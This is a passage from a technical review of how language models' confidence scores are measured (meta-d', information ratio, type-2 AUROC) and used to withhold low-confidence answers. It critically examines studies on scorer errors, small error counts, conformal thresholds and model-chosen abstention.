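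Servajean and Servajean estimated M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium on three two-way tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". Each estimate used 10,000 or 20,000 sentences. The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence ratings left out some of the available evidence. AUROC mostly followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9 across the nine combinations of model and task. Mistral Medium had a higher M-ratio on speech versus writing than DeepSeek had on positive versus negative, but a lower AUROC.

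In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues use the difference between a model's actual d′ and the d′ that an ideal observer would need, instead of the ratio. When models stated their confidence directly, this measure varied across datasets by about 1% of its average, compared with 63% for ECE and 40% for the Brier score. Wang and colleagues take this stability as evidence that they have separated metacognition from task ability. Stability alone is weak evidence, because a measure that gave every model the same value on every dataset would be even more stable. They also report that stronger models such as GPT-4 have better metacognition, but other studies have not consistently found this.

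### Measuring confidence on open-ended questions

Meta-d′ requires the first decision to be between two options. A model asked which Australian state Albury is in can give any answer, so the questions don't divide into two kinds from which to compute a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. One workaround treats "correct" and "incorrect" as the two kinds, and the model's confidence as its response. But d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness. Both measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so their ratio stays near 1 regardless of the model.

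An earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, by the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli, used the M-ratio in this way, but the current version drops it. The small remaining differences in the ratio between models mostly reflected whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean, who are less strict, accept that researchers can relabel open-ended answers as correct or incorrect, but warn that the assumptions behind meta-d′ may then fail.

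Cacioli's replacement asks how much the confidence score reduces uncertainty about correctness. If a model is right with probability p, the uncertainty before anyone sees a score is the entropy

H(correctness) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50% accuracy and 0.47 bits at 90%. The information I between confidence and correctness is this entropy minus the average entropy that remains once the score is known. The measure is the share of the uncertainty that the score removes:

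information ratio = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

Six of the ten answers are right, so the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, H, is 0.97 bits. Four of the five highest-scoring answers are right, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty in that group. Two of the five lowest-scoring answers are right, which leaves 0.97 bits. The average is 0.85 bits, so the score removes about 0.12 bits, or 13% of the original uncertainty.

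The ratio applies to any task with right and wrong answers, but small samples inflate it. If ten answers were split into ten groups of one, no uncertainty would remain within any group and the ratio would be 1. Cacioli therefore uses eight groups for thousands of answers, shuffles the scores 2,000 times, and subtracts the information that appears by chance.

### Four open models and a faulty scorer

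*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* applied this measure to four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions from a second set, Natural Questions, at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. The confidence score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. At a temperature of 1, the trivia results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Information ratio | Type-2 AUROC |
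| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 |

The information ratio is nearly twice as high for the Llama base model as for Gemma. AUROC ranks the four models in the same order, so on these data using the information ratio instead changes only how large the differences appear. The choice of measure would matter more for models whose accuracies differ more.

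For all four models, confidence was least informative on science and technology. Gemma's information ratio was 0.079 there and 0.275 on popular culture, so a single average would hide most of the difference. The Llama base model's ratio varied much less, from 0.256 to 0.331. As temperature rose from 0.3 to 1, accuracy fell for all four models, but the information ratios of three stayed within a range of 0.03. The Llama base model's confidence became more informative.

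The paper originally reported, as its main result, that less accurate models had more informative confidence. The four models' ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by information ratio. Mistral had the lowest accuracy and the highest ratio, and Gemma had the highest accuracy and the lowest ratio.

That result depended on an automatic scorer, which accepted an answer only if it matched an entry in a list of approved answers exactly or almost letter for letter. If the list had "Paris", a model that wrote "The capital of France is Paris" would get no credit. When people checked 1,200 answers, they found that the scorer had rejected 53% of the answers they accepted from one model and 26% of those they accepted from another. Some models were wordier than others, so the scorer penalised them much more.

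The repaired scorer also accepts an answer that contains an approved answer as a run of consecutive words. This raised its agreement with the human markers from 76% to 86% but introduced 1.4% false acceptances. Every model's accuracy rose, by 2.7 to 13.3 percentage points. Mistral's rose the most, from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its information ratio fell from 0.328 to 0.206, which moved it from first place to third.

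Random marking errors would normally make a confidence score look worse, since they blur the difference between right and wrong answers. The errors in Mistral's labels made its score look better instead, and its AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792 when they were corrected. The right answers that the scorer had marked wrong must therefore have tended to have low confidence scores, so marking them wrong made the model's low confidence look justified.

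The inverse rank correlation between accuracy and metacognition weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on the trivia questions and vanished on Natural Questions. Even −0.80 is weak evidence with four models, because a random ordering would produce a correlation at least that negative one time in six. The original ranking was also fragile, because the accuracies of Mistral and the Llama base model differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

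The weakness in science and technology, the temperature result, and the link between informative confidence and the gain from abstaining all held up. The claim that Gemma's confidence is the least informative on both sets of questions is doubtful, because Mistral's is lower in the paper's own figures for Natural Questions, at 0.085 against Gemma's 0.108. The labels are also still imperfect. In a further check of seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the repaired scorer rejected were right, and that rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

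Scoring errors can create a false link between models' accuracy and metacognition, because both are calculated from the same marks. If the scorer is harsher on one model, that model's measured accuracy falls and its measured discrimination changes too. The scorer's overall rate of agreement with human markers would not reveal this bias, so researchers have to check a sample of answers from each model separately, including answers the scorer rejected.

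### How few errors make the measure unstable

Accurate labels do not help much in testing whether a score separates right answers from wrong ones if there are hardly any wrong answers. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 artificial case descriptions and asked models whether each patient had Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive impairment related to depression. Each case appeared in three prompt wordings. Excluding cases that were undecidable by design left 108 trials per model. The error counts below are calculated from the published accuracies.

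| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Type-2 AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 94.4% | 6 | 0.873 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5 nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0 | undefined |

With six errors, each wrong answer appears in a sixth of the pairs of right and wrong answers that AUROC compares. If one wrong answer's score rose from below every right answer's to above them all, AUROC would fall by 0.17, almost twice the difference between GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini. Only GPT-5 nano made enough errors that no single answer could change its AUROC by more than 0.03. Nazzal suggests that newer or nominally stronger models may not have better metacognitive sensitivity, and rightly calls the comparison exploratory.

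The errors are not independent either. The 108 trials come from 36 cases, with three trials each. GPT-4.1 nano made seven errors in its main run, one more than in the run in the table, and all seven fell under two conditions with three cases each. Five were in moderate Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting evidence, where the model was right 44% of the time but reported an average confidence of 73%. It was underconfident elsewhere, so its overall ECE of 0.151 mostly reflects underconfidence and doesn't identify the one condition in which a clinician would have needed a warning.

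The task has two possible diagnoses, so Nazzal could also compute an M-ratio. It was 0.31, a meta-d′ of 1.07 divided by a d′ of 3.46. But the model never mistook a depression case for Alzheimer-type decline, and a false-alarm rate of zero makes d′ infinite. The usual correction adds half an error to keep it finite. One real false alarm would have reduced d′ to about 3.0, so the denominator depends heavily on this correction.

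Small numbers of errors also weaken another report of an inverse link, across 20 models. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli asked models to keep or withdraw each answer and found that their ranks for accuracy and for metacognition were "largely inverted". Zhipu AI's GLM-5 came first in accuracy and ninth in metacognition. The metacognition ranking used the difference between how often a model withdrew wrong answers and how often it withdrew right ones, averaged over five groups of tasks. GLM-5 made only 20 errors across all five, so its withdrawal rates for wrong answers rested on few cases. A later analysis of the same answers, Cacioli's *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), pooled the groups and measured the correlation between keeping an answer and being right. GLM-5 had the highest correlation of the 20 models.

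### Thirty-three models by subject

The largest of these surveys, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), gave 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and asked for an answer followed by a confidence from 0 to 100. Type-2 AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, no better than chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. These overall figures were fairly stable. The models' AUROCs on two random halves of the questions had a correlation of 0.87. Even with this many questions, though, the accurate models made few errors in any one subject.

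The questions fell into six subject groups of 250 each.

| Subject group | Average type-2 AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

Confidence was most informative on applied subjects such as law, medicine and accounting, even though average accuracy was lowest there. The low figure for science fits the result from the four smaller models, which were tested with trivia questions and token probabilities. But after correction for the number of comparisons, the only reliable differences were between applied subjects and four of the other five groups. The ranking may also depend on how Cacioli grouped the subjects, because AUROCs for two subjects in the same group were no more alike across models than AUROCs for subjects in different groups.

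The survey cannot reliably show how any one model's AUROC varies by subject. The median number of errors per model and subject group was 20, and 28 of the 198 combinations had fewer than 10. Claude Opus 4.6 made eight errors in the humanities, and the 95% interval for its AUROC there runs from 0.42 to 0.94. Subject profiles measured on two halves of the questions had a correlation of only 0.16.

A narrow interval can be misleading when a model makes few errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on science, and Cacioli argues that this is more than sampling noise because the science interval runs only from 0.47 to 0.50. But the model made only seven errors in science, and an interval that narrow suggests that it gave all seven nearly the same high confidence. The method resamples the observed answers, so it cannot produce a low-confidence error if none occurred.

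Comparing two versions of a model on the same questions helps explain why its AUROC changed. AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771 between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and from 0.708 to 0.798 between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Cacioli examined the questions that the older model in each pair had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 got 83% of them right, but it was nearly as confident as its predecessor on the rest, and its new errors had an average confidence of 91. Most of its gain came from removing confident errors. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35%, but its confidence on the remaining errors fell by eight points. That drop is better evidence of improved self-assessment than Gemma 4's gain, and AUROC alone would not have distinguished the two cases.

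The first version of the survey also reported that the confidence of GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, varied widely but had an AUROC of only 0.530. The software caused this apparent failure by filling in 50 for the 980 of 1,500 answers where it found no confidence it could read. On the 518 usable answers, the AUROC is 0.800, but that figure isn't reliable either because those answers are not a random sample.

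### Whether the validity screen predicts anything

A low AUROC does not reveal why a score fails. A model might keep every answer, withdraw every answer, or choose at random. Cacioli proposes a screen that separates these cases before anyone computes further measures, modelled on the checks that psychologists run to see whether someone has answered a personality questionnaire in earnest. For a keep-or-withdraw decision, it calls a model's signal Invalid if one of these patterns is firmly established:

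- the model keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers
- it withdraws at least half of its right answers
- it withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones

A signal is Valid only if the model withdraws wrong answers detectably more often than right ones. Otherwise the result is Indeterminate.

The screen classified 15 of the 20 models as Valid, four as Indeterminate and one as Invalid. The Invalid model was DeepSeek-R1, which withdrew 95% of its right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, which looks like blanket confidence, but 24 errors are too few to be sure. Establishing blanket confidence takes 35 errors if the model keeps all of them, and 139 if it keeps 95%. When Cacioli applied the screen to random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models got the same result at least 90% of the time.

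An earlier paper, *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026), made the stronger claim that the screen predicted how well a model's confidence would work for abstention. Type-2 AUROC averaged 0.624 for Valid models and 0.357 for Invalid ones, a difference of 2.81 standard deviations.

The screen and the outcome came from the same data. Both used the same 20 models, the same questions and the same decisions to keep or withdraw. The outcome added only a second decision, whether to bet on the answer. For a keep-or-withdraw decision alone, AUROC follows directly from the two shares that the screen examines:

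AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of right answers kept − share of wrong answers kept)

Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct, for example, kept right answers 21.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so its AUROC on that decision is 0.61. A screen that sorts models by how often they keep right and wrong answers is bound to predict this AUROC, which is computed from the same rates. Cacioli now calls the comparison "close to circular" and has withdrawn the claim. In the earlier paper, Cacioli had also screened models on one half of the questions and measured AUROC on the other, but according to the correction, the models' classifications stayed fixed throughout, so this did not test the screen on unseen questions.

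Part of the original difference came from faulty records. DeepSeek-R1 had seemed to keep its wrong answers and withdraw its right ones, with an AUROC of 0.031. It had declined to answer 71 of 72 free-text questions, but the software recorded each refusal as an answer that the model had kept and bet on, and the scorer then marked it wrong. Across all models, about half of the errors recorded on these questions were right answers, such as (1 + √5)/2 where the answer key had "golden ratio". Without the free-text questions, R1 made six errors and withdrew all of them, but six errors are too few to show whether its decisions track correctness.

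A fairer test compares the screen with results from other questions. The MMLU survey also covered all 20 models, and their AUROC there was unrelated to how well their keep-or-withdraw decisions tracked correctness (rank correlation −0.07). R1, which failed the screen, had an AUROC of 0.769 on MMLU, while three Gemma 3 models that passed had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57. Both the prompt and the questions changed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered. Cacioli has not yet tried the screen on new questions with the original prompt.

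For stated percentages, the result also depends on the threshold the operator sets. Cacioli found 24 of the 33 surveyed models Invalid at a threshold of 50, because almost all their answers, right or wrong, scored above 50. Raising the threshold to 90 made 28 of the 33 Valid.

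## Withholding answers below a threshold

Selective prediction starts with questions that have known answers and resemble the ones users will ask. The model answers all of them, an engineer marks each answer right or wrong, and a program sorts the answers by confidence score. The sorted list shows how many errors each possible threshold would let through. The engineer picks a threshold, and when users ask questions, the system withholds any answer that scores below it.

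The model produces an answer even when the system withholds it, so the operator can raise or lower the threshold later without changing the model. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) contrasts this approach with models that have learned to abstain. An operator can withhold more of such a model's answers but cannot recover the ones it never gave.

### The risk-coverage curve

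For the ten invented answers, the possible thresholds give these results:

| Lowest score released | Coverage | Right answers | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .85 | 30% | 3 of 3 | 0% |
| .80 | 40% | 3 of 4 | 25% |
| .75 | 50% | 4 of 5 | 20% |
| .70 | 60% | 5 of 6 | 17% |
| .60 | 70% | 5 of 7 | 29% |
| .50 | 80% | 6 of 8 | 25% |
| .40 | 90% | 6 of 9 | 33% |
| .30 | 100% | 6 of 10 | 40% |

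Accuracy is 60% when the system answers everything, 80% at half coverage and 100% at 30% coverage. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The curve can rise and fall as coverage grows. Here it rises when the wrong answer with confidence .80 is included, then falls as the next two answers, both right, are added. With thousands of answers the curve is smoother, except at low coverage, where the risk still depends on a few answers.

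The area under the curve (AURC) summarises it in one number, and lower is better. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) computes it as the average selective risk over every possible cut-off:

AURC = (1/N) Σₖ (share of errors among the k highest-scoring answers)

The ten answers have an AURC of 0.19. Shuffling the scores would give 0.40 on average, which is the overall error rate, and a perfect ordering would give 0.11. The score therefore gets about three-quarters of the way from random to perfect.

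The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) depends on a model's accuracy as well as on how well its confidence scores rank its answers. A model that is right 95% of the time has an AURC of about 0.05 even if its scores are random, so AURC cannot show which of two models with different accuracies has the better confidence scores. It also weights every level of coverage equally, including levels that no operator would use.

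### Setting the threshold from the cost of an error

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. An answer that is right with probability p then earns on average

p − c × (1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses c points and withholding an answer scores zero. A system whose chance of being right is p should then answer only when p > c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% if an error loses 1 point, 75% if it loses 3 and 90% if it loses 9.

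*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces rules of this kind to Chow, who in 1970 derived when a classifier should decline to decide, given the penalties for an error and for declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) instead starts from a required confidence t and sets the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), which is 3 points when t is 75%. The paper misprints the 3 as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gives the correct figure.

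The rule is sensitive to calibration because it depends on the true probability that an answer is right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. If the model states 80% but is right only 60% of the time, the same answer loses 0.6 points on average (0.6 − 3 × 0.4). Underconfidence loses only the points that the withheld answers would have earned, at most 1 each.

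With enough marked answers, an engineer can set the threshold without trusting the stated numbers, by finding the score below which fewer than 75% of answers are right. What matters is the accuracy of answers near the threshold, which is lower than the average accuracy of everything above it if the score ranks answers well. An identity in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) shows why confusing the two is costly. In units where a right answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one costs τ, with τ the required probability,

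average payoff = coverage × (accuracy of released answers − τ)

An operator who lowers the threshold until exactly 75% of the released answers are right therefore scores zero, the same as a system that never answers. This happens at 80% coverage in the table, where the points for six right answers cancel the penalty for two wrong ones. Stopping at 60% coverage scores 2 points, stopping at 30% scores 3, and answering everything scores −6.

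The best threshold for these ten answers is .85, but only because a single wrong answer scored .80. The best threshold could easily be different for ten other answers.

### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal methods use held-out answers to turn a score of any quality into a statistical guarantee. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes one version for abstention. For each candidate threshold, a program counts the errors among the released answers and calculates the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with that count. It then picks the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping this upper limit at or below the target.

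The three right answers at the top of the table show why the upper limit matters. Even if 54% of released answers were wrong, three in a row would still be right one time in ten, so three out of three only shows, at 90% confidence, that the error rate is below 54%. Certifying an error rate of 10% takes at least 22 released answers with no errors. If the score is poor, the method may certify no threshold, and the system then abstains on every question.

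The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same source as the held-out ones. It applies to the average over all released answers, not to each group of questions separately. Salem and colleagues tested three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of question groups shifted, a single threshold exceeded the per-group error target in up to 47% of trials. Setting a threshold for each group eliminated the violations in 500 trials on one set of science questions for two of the models, but reduced the share of questions answered by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, the system with per-group thresholds either answered no questions or, for one model, still slightly exceeded the target.

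Choosing a threshold by scanning many candidates can push the error rate above the target, even when new questions come from the same source as the held-out data. With a target of 20%, the error rate in the table is too high at 40% coverage but meets the target at 50% and 60%. A rule that takes the highest coverage that meets the target will sometimes pick a point where the measured error rate is low by chance. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs an exact case in which a published rule of this kind exceeds its target. The paper's correction keeps the error rate within the target on average over repeated draws of held-out data, but the single threshold an operator installs can still have a higher error rate than that average.

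An operator also has to check what a method guarantees. Some conformal methods return a set of candidate answers and guarantee how often, across all questions, the set includes the right one. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) used such sets to decide when to answer, with an error target of 10%. This approach released more answers than any other method on both models tested, but 24.5% of the released answers were wrong on one model and 12.1% on the other.

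The evidence on whether a threshold still works on new data is mixed. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) repeatedly split a test set into random halves, set a threshold on one half for a chosen abstention rate, and applied it to the other. The abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. This is the easiest case because both halves have the same kinds of question, and it tests how often the system abstains rather than how often it errs. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds for the error rate in a system that replaces doubtful details with vaguer ones. The error rate was close to the target on average over 500 runs per dataset, though individual runs may have exceeded it.

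*SHIFT-JEV* found that a single threshold on the top option's probability did not work well across tasks, and suggests that this is because the number of options varies. A top probability of 0.5 is a tie when there are two options, but can be a clear lead when there are ten.

### How much accuracy abstention buys

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* measured how accuracy changed when models answered only the half of the trivia questions with the highest average log-probability. The table shows results for three of the four open models it tested. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, compares each gain with the gain from a perfect ranking at the same coverage.

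| Model | Information ratio | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, top half | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.300 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.263 | 58.4% | 82.8% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.151 | 62.7% | 80.1% | 47% |

These are large gains from a score that requires no extra resources, but half the answers were withheld, and between 17% and 26% of those released were still wrong. The study set its cutoff by ranking the test questions and keeping the top half, so it did not test a threshold set in advance.

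Across all four models, the ranking by gain matched the ranking by information ratio, a rank correlation of +1.00. Cacioli presents this as a practical benefit of informative confidence. With four models, a random ordering would match one time in 24. The two quantities also come from the same answers and scores, and a score that concentrates right answers in the top half will raise both. The match also depends on measuring the gain in percentage points. Measured as a share of the possible gain, the instruction-tuned Llama ranks above the base model. The perfect correlation on the corrected labels puts Mistral third, though the paper's text still describes it as the model that benefits most from abstaining, a claim left over from the faulty scorer.

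Withholding less confident answers also reduced errors on a different task and with a larger model. *Safety-Flag* (2026) had six open models of up to 32 billion parameters judge whether content was harmful. For every model, the most confident half of the judgements contained fewer errors than a random half. The error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 46.4% to 33.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's drop was larger in percentage points, but about a third of its released judgements were still wrong.

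Qwen2.5 32B's confidence also distinguished right judgements from wrong ones within individual benchmarks. *Safety-Flag* tested this by ranking the judgements in each benchmark separately, because the gain could have come from the model being more confident on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. The error rate at half coverage was 4.9%, almost as low as before.

There is less evidence on commercial models. *Knowledge before Reasoning* (2026) tested five models, including Google's Gemini, on classifying enzymes and stating their confidence. Releasing only the high-confidence answers raised accuracy to about 90%. Confidence was useful for all five models, though Gemini had the worst area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

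### Whether a verification pass is worth its cost

P(True) asks a model to verify its own answer, which takes a second prompt, so it is worth using only if it beats the log-probability. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares the two methods on five open models of up to 8 billion parameters. It uses two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge, which tests reasoning and knowledge of science, and TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions.

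Each model assigned a log-probability to the text of every option, and the option with the highest average per token became the answer. The first confidence score was that option's probability after rescaling the probabilities of all options to sum to one. The second was P(True) for the same answer. The third used summed log-probabilities instead of averages, which sometimes changes the answer. The table gives type-2 AUROC.

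| Model | ARC: averaged | ARC: P(True) | ARC: summed | TruthfulQA: averaged | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: summed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
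| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On ARC-Challenge, verification did much better than the averaged score for the two Qwen models and Phi-2. The gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since the averaged score was hardly better than chance for any model. TinyLlama and DeepSeek-R1-Distill answered only 28% of these questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Their low AUROCs are weak evidence about verification, because a model that is mostly guessing has little basis for separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

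The summed score removes much of the advantage. It had a higher AUROC than P(True) for all five models on TruthfulQA, and a better AURC in eight of the ten comparisons. On ARC-Challenge, Phi-2's P(True) had the higher AUROC but the worse AURC, 0.275 against 0.233. The two measures can disagree because Phalod tested the summed score on answers that the same score had selected. Those answers were probably right more often, which lowers AURC even if the confidence score ranks them less well. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of better answers from the effect of better confidence scores. Both matter to an operator, and the summed score provides them without a second prompt.

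The choice between scores can also depend on how strict the error target is. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Questions | Score | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | averaged | 36.9% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | P(True) | 27.1% | 12.1% | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | summed | 23.5% | 14.8% | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA | averaged | 44.4% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
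| TruthfulQA | P(True) | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.3% |
| TruthfulQA | summed | 37.5% | 25.7% | 11.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, the summed score is better for an operator who wants to answer most questions, and verification is better for one who can tolerate only 10% errors. On TruthfulQA, verification raised AUROC from 0.593 to 0.667, but an operator with a strict error limit could still release under 1% of the answers. Some wrong answers must have had the highest P(True) values, and improvements lower in the ranking do not help an operator who releases only the top-ranked answers.

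For Qwen2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge, P(True) ranked answers better than the averaged score but was less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.239 compared with 0.166. An engineer would have to set the threshold using answers already marked correct or incorrect, because applying the 75% rule directly to P(True) could release the wrong answers.

TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA means that its wrong answers usually had a higher P(True) than its right ones. Releasing only the half of its answers with the highest P(True) raised its error rate from 73.5% to 81.6%. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.637, better than either log-probability score. But an operator would need answers already marked right or wrong to know that the score was backwards, and it was not backwards on ARC-Challenge. The prompt's wording also affects AUROC. Presenting the check as an audit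 raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had earlier found verification much more useful on TruthfulQA. They had Google's PaLM 2 Large write free-form answers instead of choosing from a list. AUROC was 0.398 for summed log-probability, 0.501 for average log-probability and 0.738 when the model judged whether the answer was correct. Paraphrase and length distort log-probabilities more in free-form answers, which gives verification an advantage it lacks in multiple choice. Model ability may matter too, since the same check reached only 0.485 with the older GPT-3. Each score was used to choose its own answer from four samples, so this comparison has the same problem as Phalod's summed score.

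### Scores that ranked answers worse than chance

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, report a failure of P(True) on a much larger number of answers. They sampled 128 answers from Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, for each of 12,032 exam questions at a high temperature of 1.5. They split each question's answers into 16 groups of eight and took the most common answer in each group, producing 192,512 group answers.

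P(True) had an AUROC of 0.472 on these answers. Of the quarter with the highest values, 32.1% were correct, compared with 35.4% of all the answers, so withholding the rest would have slightly lowered the accuracy of the released answers. Sakai and colleagues attribute this to a small model at high temperature producing confident-sounding wrong answers that the same model then rates as correct.

Their description of P(True) as "anti-correlated with correctness" is too strong, however. Averaging eight P(True) values per group raised the AUROC to 0.614, so the model's judgements contained some information that a single reading was too noisy to show. Agreement among the eight samples did better, with an AUROC of 0.705, and needed no verification prompts.

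A score fitted to marked answers can also fail if those answers leave out the kind of error that matters. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) presents a system in which a 7-billion-parameter model answers business questions by writing database queries. Some questions are ambiguous or ask for data the database does not hold, and for these the model should ask for clarification or abstain.

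Lee's first confidence score was a hand-set rule based on the system's checks of each query. It gave most answers the same value during development, so Lee replaced it with a logistic regression, a formula with weights fitted to labeled examples. The regression's inputs included the query's length and the number of tables it joined, because long, complicated queries were more often wrong.

On the final test, the system returned 37 answers, of which 24 were right. The fitted model did worse than the rule on every measure:

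| Measure (lower is better) | Hand-set rule | Fitted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AURC | 0.164 | 0.436 |
| Brier score | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| ECE | 0.189 | 0.337 |

Random scores would have had an AURC of about 0.35, the overall error rate, so the fitted model ranked these answers worse than chance. Lee had trained it only on answerable questions, but all 13 errors in the test were answers to questions that the system should have declined or asked the user to clarify. A short, simple query can run without error even when the database can't answer the question, and nothing in the training data would have lowered the model's confidence in such a query. The size of the difference is uncertain because the test had only 37 answers, but a larger test would not fill the gap in the training data.

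The threshold for the fitted model did not carry over to new questions either. Lee chose it on 80 validation tasks, where adding the threshold and sending some doubtful questions to a larger model raised successes from 58 to 59. On 80 test tasks from different question templates, the same settings reduced successes from 45 to 43. The share of answerable questions that the system answered fell from 70% to 60%. It made no errors on those it answered, but some of the answers it withheld were right.

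## Letting the model decide whether to answer

Many systems let the model decide whether to answer instead of applying a threshold. The prompt allows it to reply "I don't know", pass a question to someone else or turn down a task, and the system accepts whatever the model outputs. A model can have good information about its own accuracy and not use it, because nothing requires it to base the decision on that information. It can also follow its confidence consistently and still decide badly, because its confidence is too high.

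### Whether confidence drives abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, in four phases. In the first phase, the models had to pick an option. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to be calibrated on 1,000 other questions. In a separate prompt, they showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

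The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% in the first phase, when it had to answer every question. If it would otherwise have repeated its first-phase answers, about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been right.

The table compares these decisions with a threshold on token probability. The last column estimates what the accuracy would be if the same number of answers were released, choosing those with the highest token probability. The estimate uses the published type-2 AUROCs (0.746, 0.703 and 0.631) and assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

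| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Share answered | Accuracy when free to abstain | Estimated accuracy with a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 43.4% | 69.1% | 82% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65.8% | 56.2% | 71.4% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 72.8% | 57.1% | 60% |

The fourth column is calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers. The paper's printed figures, 73.1% for Qwen and 60.5% for Gemma, don't match those shares.

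By this estimate, letting GPT-4o decide whether to answer lowered its accuracy by about 13 points. The prompt may account for part of the loss, because it gave the models a reason to abstain other than low confidence. It falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The models' preferred answers also sometimes changed after the first phase. GPT-4o's first-phase answer was still the leading option on only 82% of the questions.

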